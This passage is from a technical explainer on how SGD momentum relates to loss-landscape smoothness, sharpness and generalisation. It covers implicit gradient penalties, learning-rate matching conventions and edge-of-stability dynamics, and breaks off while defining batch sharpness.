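# Momentum, loss-landscape smoothness and generalisation in neural networks

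## The claim and the quantities it involves

Momentum is a modification of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps. At each step, plain SGD takes a small random batch of training examples, calculates which direction of change in the parameters would reduce the error on that batch fastest, and moves them slightly in that direction. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the new one, so the parameters keep moving partly in their previous direction. The mathematician Boris Polyak proposed this in 1964 to speed up optimisation, and the main neural-network software libraries now include it.

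Researchers have also reported that networks trained with momentum often do better on data outside the training set. However, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) analysed SGD without momentum in *Train faster, generalize better*, and according to *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2021), they conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen performance on new data.

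One explanation for the benefit is that momentum leads training to a smoother region, where the error changes gently as the parameters change, and that this smoothness improves results on new data. Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023) argue for both claims in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*. They calculate that momentum strengthens gradient descent's existing bias towards flatter regions, and conclude that this explains the higher test accuracy.

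Either link, from momentum to smoothness or from smoothness to accuracy, can fail while the other holds. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum led to flatter regions than plain SGD when batches were small and to sharper ones when batches were large. The second link fails if, for example, every unit in one layer of a network has switched off. The network then gives the same answer to every input, so its accuracy is no better than guessing, yet the region around it is flat in almost every direction because most of its parameters have no effect on the error.

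Evidence that momentum improves generalisation would not establish that it does so through the smoothness of the loss landscape. In *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, Jelassi and Li (2022) constructed a classification problem in which momentum provably improves results on new data through a different mechanism. Past gradients help the network learn a shared feature from examples that plain gradient descent would only memorise.

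### Results on new data

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network is on an example. Hardt and colleagues write f(w; z) for the loss of a network with parameters w on an example z. The training loss is the average of f(w; z) over the training examples. What matters in use is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, which researchers estimate with a test set, a collection of examples that they keep out of training. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. (Hardt and colleagues subtract in the other order, and *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) takes the absolute value, which changes the sign but not the size.) Rearranged, the definition reads:

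loss on new data = training loss + generalisation gap

Momentum could lower the test loss by reducing either the training loss or the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). If it only speeds up training, the training loss will be lower after a fixed number of steps and the test result may well be better, even though the gap is unchanged and smoothness plays no part.

Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. It is related to the loss but distinct from it. With two possible labels, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 51% and a network that gives it 99% have the same accuracy on that example but very different losses. Leclerc and Madry (2020), in *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training*, describe the loss as only a surrogate for the real objective, test accuracy.

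A smaller generalisation gap does not necessarily mean higher test accuracy. Suppose image classifier A correctly labels 100% of its training images and 94% of its test images, while classifier B correctly labels 90% and 89%. A's accuracy gap is six points and B's is one, yet A is five points more accurate on the test images. A proof that momentum narrows or widens the gap would therefore not show whether test accuracy rises or falls. This matters because most of the theory concerns the gap, while most of the experiments report accuracy.

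### Three measures of smoothness

In the loss landscape, each point is one setting of all the parameters, and the height at that point is the training loss. The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one for each parameter. Researchers use "smooth" for low values of at least three different quantities.

The Lipschitz constant M is the most the loss can change per unit of distance moved. For every pair of points u and v,

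|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ M‖u − v‖

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them. M is a ceiling on steepness, since the gradient can never be longer than M. The smoothness constant L is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

L is an upper bound on curvature, so a smaller L means a smoother loss. Sharpness is measured at a single point. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), or the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2023) and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) both use this definition. A flat minimum is one with low sharpness, and researchers have linked flatness to good generalisation since the 1990s.

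A simple example is the one-parameter loss f(w) = ½aw², a bowl with its bottom at zero. The slope at w is aw and the curvature is a everywhere, so L = a and the sharpness is a at every point. The slope grows without limit as w moves away from zero, so no finite M covers the whole line, but between −R and R the steepest slope is aR. With a = 4 and R = 3, L and the sharpness are both 4 and M is 12. Reducing a to 1 widens the bowl, which lowers L and the sharpness to 1 and M to 3.

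M, L and sharpness rise and fall together in a quadratic bowl, but not in general. For f(w) = w⁴ between −1 and 1, the slope is 4w³ and the curvature is 12w², so the largest slope, M, is 4 and the largest curvature, L, is 12. This value of L is three times that of the steeper of the two bowls, yet the sharpness at the minimum is zero. A straight line with slope 12 has M = 12 and L = 0. We can therefore infer little about L from low sharpness at the end of training, and L is only an upper bound on sharpness.

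Notation differs between papers. Wang and Choromanska (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models*, use M and L as above, although their definition of Lipschitz continuity mistakenly repeats the inequality for L. Hardt and colleagues use L for the Lipschitz constant and β, which usually denotes momentum elsewhere, for the smoothness constant. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* swaps M and L. All of these works also require the inequalities to hold for the loss on each example, whereas sharpness concerns the average loss over the training set.

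M, L and sharpness all describe what happens when the parameters change. A network can also be smooth in its inputs, meaning that a small change to an image changes the output only a little. This is a separate property, although the literature uses the term Lipschitz constant for it too. For example, if a model with one parameter w predicts wx from an input x, its prediction changes by w for each unit of change in x. With the squared loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer, the curvature in w is x², which doesn't depend on w. Doubling w therefore makes the model twice as sensitive to its input without changing the sharpness.

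### What momentum could make smoother

An optimiser does not change the loss landscape. The network's architecture, the training data and the choice of loss function fix the landscape before training starts, so M and L over the whole landscape are the same with or without momentum. Regularisation and batch normalisation, which Wang and Choromanska list among the techniques for making a loss smoother, do change the function itself. Taken literally, then, "momentum makes the loss smoother" is false, but the literature contains three other possible meanings.

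The most common version of the claim is that momentum makes training end in a flatter region of an unchanged landscape. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues test this directly by tracking sharpness during training with and without momentum. Such comparisons need the same task, the same network and ideally the same starting point. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) divides a trained network's sharpness into a part that the problem requires and a part that the training method adds. Only the second part can be used to judge an optimiser. The paper describes SGD's tendency towards flatness or sharpness as still a paradox, so researchers have no settled baseline for judging momentum.

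Another possibility is that the optimiser behaves as if it were descending a different, smoother loss. Ghosh and colleagues derive a modified loss that adds a penalty on steep gradients. *Momentum Does Not Reduce Stochastic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sato and Iiduka, 2024) uses a loss whose value at each point is the mean of the original loss over random displacements of typical size δ. Averaging shrinks ripples that are narrow compared with δ, but it does not widen a broad bowl. For example, averaging ½aw² over displacements centred on zero adds a constant and leaves the curvature at a. In their analysis, δ is the learning rate times √(C²/b), where C² is the variance of the gradient noise (the difference between the batch gradient and the gradient on the whole training set) and b is the batch size. The formula does not include the momentum factor, and Sato and Iiduka conclude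 that momentum adds nothing to this kind of smoothing.

The remaining possibility is that a training run follows a path where the curvature stays below L, which is the worst case over a whole region. With the loss w⁴, the curvature never exceeds 3 on a path that stays between −0.5 and 0.5, although L for the full interval is 12. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD*, measured something close to this, the curvature in the direction of each update. In full-batch training, where every step uses the gradient on the whole training set, they saw this curvature stay near zero and then jump, at which point the loss began to oscillate and training slowed. Momentum postponed the jump. This is evidence about the speed of training, but it doesn't show whether the final network is in a flatter region.

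### The update rules

Write g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each step goes. Plain SGD updates the parameters by

w ← w − ηg

Heavy-ball momentum, the form that the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries implement, keeps a running sum v that starts at zero:

v ← βv + g, then w ← w − ηv

The momentum factor β lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. The sum gives the latest gradient a weight of 1, the one before it β, the one before that β², and so on. Many papers write the same rule in terms of positions,

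wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where the last term is the share of the previous step that carries over. With a constant learning rate the two versions produce identical steps.

The normalised form replaces the sum with a weighted average:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then w ← w − ηm

In the normalised form, m is 1 − β times the heavy-ball v, so the learning rate must be 1/(1 − β) times as large to take the same steps. In the standard example, given by Sato and Iiduka, heavy-ball momentum with a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.9 is the same algorithm as the normalised form with a learning rate of 1.0. They also point out that many papers call the normalised form "SGD with momentum". Learning rates for momentum below refer to the heavy-ball form unless otherwise stated.

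The factor 1/(1 − β) comes from the heavy-ball sum. If β is 0.9 and the gradient stays constant at g, the sum grows from g to 1.9g, then 2.71g, and levels off at g/(1 − β), which is 10g. Each step is then ten times as long as a plain SGD step with the same learning rate η, so the effective learning rate is η/(1 − β). *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) explains that this is a good summary only if the gradient changes little while the sum is building up. The sum needs about 22 steps to reach 90% of its final value at β = 0.9, and about 230 at β = 0.99. With a large learning rate, the gradient can change a great deal in that time, and the effective learning rate may then fail to capture the effect of momentum.

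Momentum visibly smooths the path taken during training, but a smoother path is not evidence of a smoother landscape or a better network. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) analyse a case with a steady gradient plus independent random noise, using the normalised form of momentum and the same learning rate for both methods. Momentum multiplies the variance of each step by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 at β = 0.9. But the noise in each gradient also affects later steps, so it accumulates almost as much as it would without momentum. By their formula, the variance of the final position after 1,000 steps is only about 1% below that of plain SGD.

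SGD and its momentum variants are all local optimisers because they improve the parameters step by step, using gradient information near the current point, and do not search the whole landscape. In distributed training, where many machines, called workers, train copies of a network, "local optimiser" has another meaning. It is the method each worker runs by itself for a number of steps before the workers combine their results. In federated learning, a form of distributed training in which the data stay on separate devices, each worker also has its own training loss, and a flat region of one worker's loss need not be flat for the combined loss. *Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning* (2023) presents a method aimed at finding a flat minimum that is consistent across workers.

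### Three ways to match two runs

An experiment that compares training with and without momentum has to set a learning rate for each run, and much of the disagreement about momentum depends on that choice. Three conventions are common. The simplest uses the same learning rate for both runs. The second matches the effective learning rate by multiplying the plain rate by 1 − β for the momentum run. The third matches the full-batch stability limit, the curvature above which the method oscillates and diverges on a quadratic loss. That limit is 2/η for plain gradient descent and 2(1 + β)/η for heavy-ball momentum, so the momentum run uses the plain rate multiplied by 1 + β. The table applies each convention to a plain run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum run with β = 0.9.

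| Run | Learning rate | Effective learning rate | Full-batch stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no momentum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Momentum, same learning rate | 0.1 | 1.0 | 38 |
| Momentum, same effective learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 380 |
| Momentum, same stability limit | 0.19 | 1.9 | 20 |

No row with momentum matches the plain run in all three columns. Ghosh and colleagues match the effective learning rate in their two-parameter example, while Phunyaphibarn and colleagues match the stability limit. Both groups call their own choice a fair comparison. At β = 0.9, the two choices give the momentum run learning rates that differ by a factor of 19.

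Matching the effective learning rate suits the question of whether momentum adds anything of its own, because it removes any benefit that plain SGD could get from a higher learning rate. Runs matched this way can still differ. Andreyev and colleagues trained a small network with batches of four examples, once with momentum at a learning rate of 0.001 and once without momentum at 0.01. The sharpness settled at about the same level in both runs, but the parameters followed different paths.

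Matching the stability limit makes sense for full-batch training, where the limit largely determines how sharp a region the run can occupy. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness under full-batch momentum rises until it reaches the limit and then levels off. The relevant limit is different for small batches, so *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* includes a correction that depends on both momentum and batch size.

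Using the same learning rate is the weakest of the three tests, because the momentum run then takes much longer steps. Leclerc and Madry trained an image classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a learning rate of 0.1, the largest momentum factor gave the worst training loss, but at 0.001, more momentum gave a lower loss. Fu and colleagues explain the reversal by the effective learning rate, arguing that longer steps help when the steps without momentum are too short and hurt when they are already long enough. Leclerc and Madry's plots of test accuracy against learning rate fit this explanation, since the curves for three momentum factors have nearly the same shape but are shifted along the learning-rate axis.

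"The same learning rate" is ambiguous unless the form of momentum is specified. Sato and Iiduka estimated the variance of the gradient noise for an image classifier at a learning rate of 0.1, and got 1,280 for plain SGD, 1,280 for the normalised form of momentum and 128 for heavy-ball momentum. A researcher using the normalised form would report that momentum leaves the noise unchanged, while one using heavy-ball momentum would report that it cuts the noise tenfold. The difference comes entirely from the learning rate, because heavy-ball momentum at 0.1 is equivalent to the normalised form at 1.0, and plain SGD at 1.0 also gave 128.

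## The hidden penalty on steep gradients

Gradient descent with momentum behaves differently from plain gradient descent even when their effective learning rates match. The difference acts like a penalty on steep gradients that isn't part of the loss function, and this is the main mathematical argument that momentum favours smoother regions. Plain gradient descent has a weaker version of the same penalty, so the derivation starts there.

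### Gradient descent and the path it approximates

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a continuous curve called the gradient flow, always moving in the direction of steepest descent. A real step keeps the direction it had at the start, so it ends slightly off the curve. One can use backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, to look for another loss whose gradient flow passes through the points where the real steps land.

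Write H for the Hessian. In a time η, the gradient flow moves the parameters from w to

w − η∇f + ½η²H∇f + smaller terms

The third term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step ends at w − η∇f, so a flow that lands there needs an extra velocity of −½ηH∇f to cancel the third term. Since H∇f is half the gradient of ‖∇f‖², the flow with this extra velocity is the gradient flow of a modified loss:

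f(w) + (η/4)‖∇f(w)‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this result and named the effect in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. On the bowl ½aw², the modified flow tracks gradient descent more closely than the original gradient flow does. With a = 4 and η = 0.05, one gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.8. Over the same time, the original flow multiplies it by 0.819 and the modified flow by 0.803.

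The penalty exists only relative to the gradient flow. A full-batch gradient descent step is exactly −η∇f, so comparing it with −η∇f would leave nothing to measure. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore uses the gradient flow as the reference when it describes an experiment for recovering the penalty from training updates. Saying that gradient descent penalises steep gradients means that larger steps lead to different places than tiny steps would. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes the effect as a bias towards paths with low gradient norms.

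This bias favours smoothness as measured by M, the greatest gradient length within a small neighbourhood, because a path with shorter gradients runs through neighbourhoods with a smaller M. The penalty's effect also depends on curvature. Its gradient is (η/2)H∇f, which, when added to the loss gradient, multiplies the component in a direction with curvature λ by 1 + ηλ/2. The penalty therefore acts most strongly in the directions where the loss curves most. Barrett and Dherin report that in their experiments the bias led to flat minima with small test errors.

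### What memory adds

A heavy-ball step adds up old gradients, each from a point that the parameters have since left. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, rewrite the step so that it depends only on the current point. Once the sum has built up, each step is about η/(1−β) times the gradient, so k steps ago the parameters were further uphill by about kη∇f/(1−β). The gradient at that earlier point was roughly

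∇f + (kη/(1−β))H∇f

With the heavy-ball weights, the sum of k times βᵏ is β/(1−β)², so the whole step is approximately

−(η/(1−β)) × [∇f + (ηβ/(1−β)²)H∇f]

This update is a plain gradient descent step at the effective learning rate, on the loss plus a penalty of ηβ/(2(1−β)²) times ‖∇f‖². The old gradients were computed higher up the slope, where directions that curve upwards were steeper, so including them makes the step larger in those directions.

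The combined step also has a finite length, so it carries the ordinary gradient descent penalty for a learning rate of η/(1−β). Adding the two coefficients gives

η/(4(1−β)) + ηβ/(2(1−β)²) = η(1+β)/(4(1−β)²)

Ghosh and colleagues obtained this total by constructing a continuous path that stays close to the momentum updates. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later derived it using a different method in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*. The coefficient starts at its value for plain gradient descent on the first step and rises to this total as past gradients accumulate.

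At an effective learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent has η = 0.01 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0025. Heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.9 has η = 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.0475, which is 19 times as large. The length of the step contributes 0.0025 of this and memory contributes 0.045. In general, the ratio of the two coefficients is (1+β)/(1−β), which is 3 at β = 0.5 and 199 at β = 0.99. The other two ways of matching runs give larger ratios at β = 0.9: 190 for the same learning rate and 361 for the same stability limit.

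In *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) support the idea of a modified loss and make it more precise. They prove that, for small enough η, full-batch heavy-ball momentum is exactly equivalent to plain gradient descent on a single modified loss if the starting velocity matches the starting position in a particular way. The usual starting velocity of zero does not meet this condition, but the run approaches the matching state exponentially fast. The next term in their expansion penalises curvature along the gradient, with a coefficient proportional to η².

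Their analysis also shows that, for small enough η, the penalty does not remove sharp minima. The modified loss has the same minima, maxima and saddle points as the original, but a different shape around them. With the coefficient of 0.0475, a minimum with curvature 1 has curvature 1.095 in the modified loss, and one with curvature 2 has 2.38. The penalty therefore increases curvature by a larger proportion at sharper minima, while the loss at each minimum stays the same. This can steer a run away from a sharp minimum during descent, but it does not push out a run that has already settled there.

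Memory does not have this effect in every optimiser, so the penalty from heavy-ball momentum cannot be assumed to hold for adaptive methods. AdamW, a common choice for training large language models, keeps one running average of gradients, with factor β₁, and another of squared gradients, with factor β₂. In Cattaneo and Shigida's 2025 analysis, the first average penalises the sum of the absolute slopes with strength β₁/(1−β₁), and the second rewards it with strength β₂/(1−β₂). At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, these strengths are 9 and 999, so the net effect is a reward for steeper slopes. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) likewise finds that in Adam, which AdamW builds on, the corresponding term typically works against small gradients.

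### An example with a whole curve of minima

In a single bowl, the penalty changes the speed of descent but not the destination. It can change the destination when many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter model that predicts w₁w₂x from an input x, and has the loss

f(w₁, w₂) = ½(y − w₁w₂x)²

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = y/x has zero loss. The squared gradient length is 2x²(w₁² + w₂²)f, so the penalty favours points near the origin. The minima closest to the origin are also the flattest, because the sharpness on the curve is x²(w₁² + w₂²).

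They started four runs from (2.8, 3.4), all with an effective learning rate of 0.01 and with β set to 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. All four ended on the curve. As predicted, each increase in β brought the end point closer to the origin.

Gradient flow never changes the difference w₁² − w₂², but a finite step of plain gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²x²r², where r is the current error y − w₁w₂x. With x = y = 1, the first plain step shrinks the difference from 3.72 to 3.69 in magnitude. The two parameters become slightly closer in magnitude, and among pairs with the same product, closer pairs lie nearer the origin. In the modified-loss description, the rate of shrinkage is proportional to the penalty coefficient, so at β = 0.9 it is 19 times as fast as without momentum. The shrinkage stops when r reaches zero.

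The example supports the link from momentum to flatness, but it cannot show that flatness improves results on new data. All the minima on the curve have the same product w₁w₂, so they make the same prediction for any given input. The flatter minima therefore have the same test loss as the sharper ones.

Lyu and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the choice of minimum does affect predictions. The model has more inputs than training examples, and each coefficient is the difference between two squared parameters. Small starting values for these parameters are known to favour solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Lyu and colleagues find that momentum's correction can act like a reduction in the starting values, which makes the solution sparser. This would help on new data if the true relationship involves only a few inputs, but could hurt if it involves many.

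### What changes with small batches

In SGD, each step reduces the loss on one batch, so the penalty applies to that batch's gradient. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the modified loss for a plain SGD step as the batch loss plus η/4 times the squared length of the batch gradient. On average, that squared length equals ‖∇f‖² plus V, the variance of the gradient noise. Plain SGD therefore penalises steepness and noise with the same coefficient, η/4.

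Ghosh and colleagues extend the calculation to momentum, where every step draws on a weighted sum of past batch losses. Averaged over random batches and expressed relative to the pull of the loss itself, their penalty is

η(1+β)/(4(1−β)²) × ‖∇f‖² + η/(4(1−β)) × V

The first coefficient is the full-batch one. The second is a quarter of the effective learning rate, the same as plain SGD's when the effective learning rates match. Ghosh and colleagues describe the stochastic penalty as about 1/(1−β) times stronger than plain SGD's even when these rates match. However, the pull of the loss grows by the same factor as the noise term, so the balance between them does not change.

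Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) separate the part of each term that comes from memory. For the noise term, with V as the variance for a batch, that part is ηβ/(2(1−β)(1+β)). Adding the part from the finite step gives η/(4(1−β)), which matches the earlier calculation.

The factor of 19 thus applies only to the full gradient, and its importance depends on how noisy training is. Suppose V is 100 times ‖∇f‖². At an effective learning rate of 0.01, the penalty is 0.2525 times ‖∇f‖² for plain SGD and 0.2975 times ‖∇f‖² for momentum with β = 0.9, an increase of 18%. Ghosh and colleagues give a different reason to expect a modest benefit. They argue that the variance of each step normally helps generalisation, and that momentum reduces this variance, which offsets much of the gain from the stronger penalty.

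### Test accuracy in trained networks

Their first network experiment trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using the full batch at each step. Plain gradient descent reached its best test accuracy, 95.72%, at a learning rate of 0.2. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.1, the best result over several values of β was 96.22%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because momentum also allowed larger effective learning rates.

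In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the effective learning rate at 0.1 and trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Each batch contained 640 images, and the training used no weight decay, dropout or learning-rate schedule. The table gives the strength of the full-gradient penalty relative to plain SGD and the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

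| β | Learning rate | Relative penalty | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-16-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 85.1 ± 5.4 | 78.7 ± 9.3 | 80.0 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 9 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 2.8 |

All four networks did best at β = 0.8. On CIFAR-100, three of the four also did best at 0.8, while ResNet-50 did slightly better at 0.5 (50.3% against 49.6%). This is evidence that momentum can do more than rescale the learning rate.

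It is weaker evidence that the penalty is the cause, because the results measure accuracy, not gradient length or sharpness. Momentum may have helped mainly by keeping training steady. For ResNet-18, the spread in accuracy across three random starts and the last five passes through the training data falls from 9.3 points to 0.4 as β rises. At low β, accuracy was still varying widely at the end of training, either between runs or from one pass to the next, and bad passes or failed runs lower the average. The full-batch stability limit was also much higher with momentum, at 180 for β = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.02, compared with 20 for plain SGD at 0.1.

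Lyu and colleagues measured a form of curvature, how fast the gradient changes along its own direction, while training a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full batches. This curvature settled at about 20 under plain gradient descent, but stayed lower and kept falling under momentum with β = 0.9. However, both runs used a learning rate of 0.1, so the momentum run had ten times the effective learning rate. A curvature of 20 is also the plain run's stability limit, where its steps are too large for the small-step derivation to be reliable.

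### Where the argument is weak

The derivation assumes small steps, which is a demanding condition with momentum. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) prove that heavy-ball momentum is equivalent to gradient descent on a sequence of modified losses if η times the largest curvature is at most (1−√β)². Above this threshold, for some quadratic losses, no rule based only on the current position reproduces the momentum updates from every starting point. At β = 0.9, the threshold is 0.0026. With a learning rate of 0.01, the guarantee covers curvatures up to 0.26, although the run remains stable up to 380.

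Across nearly the whole range between those values, momentum makes the parameter in a one-parameter bowl swing past the bottom and back, whereas a gradient flow can never cross the bottom. The formula may still describe movement in the flatter directions of a network. But full-batch training tends to push sharpness up to the stability limit, more than a thousand times beyond the threshold, where a stability argument leads to the opposite prediction, that momentum allows sharper regions.

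Ghosh and colleagues' error guarantee has a related limitation. Over a fixed training time T (T/η steps), the distance between the real and modified paths is at most a constant times η². The constant does not depend on η, but it could be large for a real network, so the theorem does not guarantee a small error at a practical learning rate. The guarantee is strongest as η approaches zero, where the penalty also disappears. The theorem also requires the loss to have four derivatives, and *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that backward error analysis implicitly assumes an even smoother function that equals its own Taylor series near the current parameters. Many networks, including ResNets, use units whose output has a kink at zero, so their losses do not strictly meet either condition.

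A more basic difficulty is that the penalty vanishes at an exact minimum, because the gradient there is zero however sharp the minimum is. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that noise could preserve the effect. They calculate that adding random noise of variance σ² to the parameters at each step produces a further penalty of (η/4)σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. This penalty remains at a minimum. They expect momentum to strengthen it but do not derive that result. Ordinary gradient noise is a less promising substitute. It can persist when the full gradient is zero, but the coefficient on V is the same with and without momentum at a matched effective learning rate, so the extra penalty due to momentum fades as the noise term becomes dominant.

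The final step links small gradients to good generalisation. It comes from work on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that seeks parameters around which the training loss stays low. Under some technical conditions, the expected loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters, plus a term that grows with the size of the parameters. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the rise in training loss over that distance by ρ‖∇f‖, and conclude that penalising the gradient keeps the bound down.

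The approximation works on a slope but fails at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. At the minimum of ½aw², ρ‖∇f‖ is zero for any a, but the true rise is ½aρ². For ρ = 0.1, that is 0.005 when a = 1 and 0.02 when a = 4. The estimate is therefore the same for the flat minimum and the sharp one, but the explanation depends on the difference between them. Even minimising a correct estimate would only lower an upper bound on the test loss, which need not lower the test loss itself. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) treat the modified loss as a reason to expect flatter minima, but describe the evidence that flatter minima generalise better as mixed.

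## How momentum changes the curvature at which training settles

The hidden penalty describes training with small steps. In practice, steps are often long enough to jump across a valley in the loss landscape. Training then depends on the stability limit, which helps explain why momentum can lead to sharper regions with large batches and flatter ones with small batches.

### The stability limit

On the quadratic loss ½aw², which has curvature a, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The run converges if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a = 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. At a = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and w moves further from the minimum with each step. A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate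 one-dimensional quadratics, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the run diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds 2/η.

With heavy-ball momentum, the update on the same bowl becomes

wₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηa)wₜ − βwₜ₋₁

At the limit, the run alternates forever between two opposite points, so wₜ₊₁ and wₜ₋₁ both equal −wₜ. Substituting these into the update gives ηa = 2 + 2β, so the limit on a is 2(1+β)/η.

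Momentum raises the curvature limit because the gradient changes sign at every bounce, so old gradients partly cancel the new one. If each gradient has size g, the size of the running sum settles at g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1+β). At β = 0.9, momentum therefore makes steps about half as long in a direction where training is bouncing, but ten times as long on a steady slope.

The same relation holds beyond quadratic losses. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (Regis, 2026) derives equations for the pairs of points an optimiser can bounce between. The pairs for heavy-ball momentum are the same as those for plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/(1+β).

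Nesterov momentum, a common variant, computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction of travel. When training oscillates across a bowl-shaped minimum, this look-ahead point is 1+2β times as far from the bottom as the current position, so the gradient there is larger by the same factor. The curvature limit is therefore 2(1+β)/(η(1+2β)), which is lower than plain gradient descent's for any positive β.

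### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that full-batch training usually reaches the sharpness limit. While sharpness is below the limit, it tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. When it reaches the limit, it stops rising and hovers there or slightly above, a regime they call the edge of stability.

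In one of their runs, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed this limit, the parameters began to oscillate along the most sharply curved direction, and the oscillation grew as it would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. It then came back down and continued to fall unevenly, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged.

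In another run, the researchers waited until the sharpness had levelled off at a limit of 200 and then reduced the learning rate, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate, rather than the shape of the landscape, had been limiting the sharpness.

A large learning rate can keep sharpness far below the level it would reach under gradient flow. When a VGG image classifier was trained with an accurate approximation of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable along that whole path, and would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the stability limit on sharpness is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

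The same pattern appeared with both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. With heavy-ball momentum at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, a larger β led training to sharper regions.

Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens, but they saw less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically drops at the end of training as the network comes to assign high probability to its correct answers.

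Alex Damian and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 for why training survives at the limit, and called it self-stabilisation. A later model makes the mechanism easy to see. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, treat two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. Under plain gradient descent, the centre of the rod moves according to the average of the gradients at its ends. If the ends lie a distance x on either side of the centre along the sharpest direction, that average is approximately

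∇f + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness. The extra term pushes the centre towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the oscillation widens. When the sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillation shrinks, the push fades and progressive sharpening can resume. Some rounds of this process are large enough to produce a visible spike in the loss and a sudden fall in sharpness. Researchers call such an event a catapult.

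### Small batches reverse the effect

In SGD, the curvature of the loss differs from batch to batch, so the sharpness of the full training loss does not reliably indicate stability. This sharpness can level off well below 2/η or never level off.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed batch sharpness as a replacement. For a batch with gradient g and Hessian H, the curvature of the batch's own loss in the direction of its own gradient is

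gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

Andreyev and colleagues define batch sharpness as the average of this ratio over random batches. The 2024 paper instead averages the numerator and denominator separately, which gives more weight to batches with large gradients.

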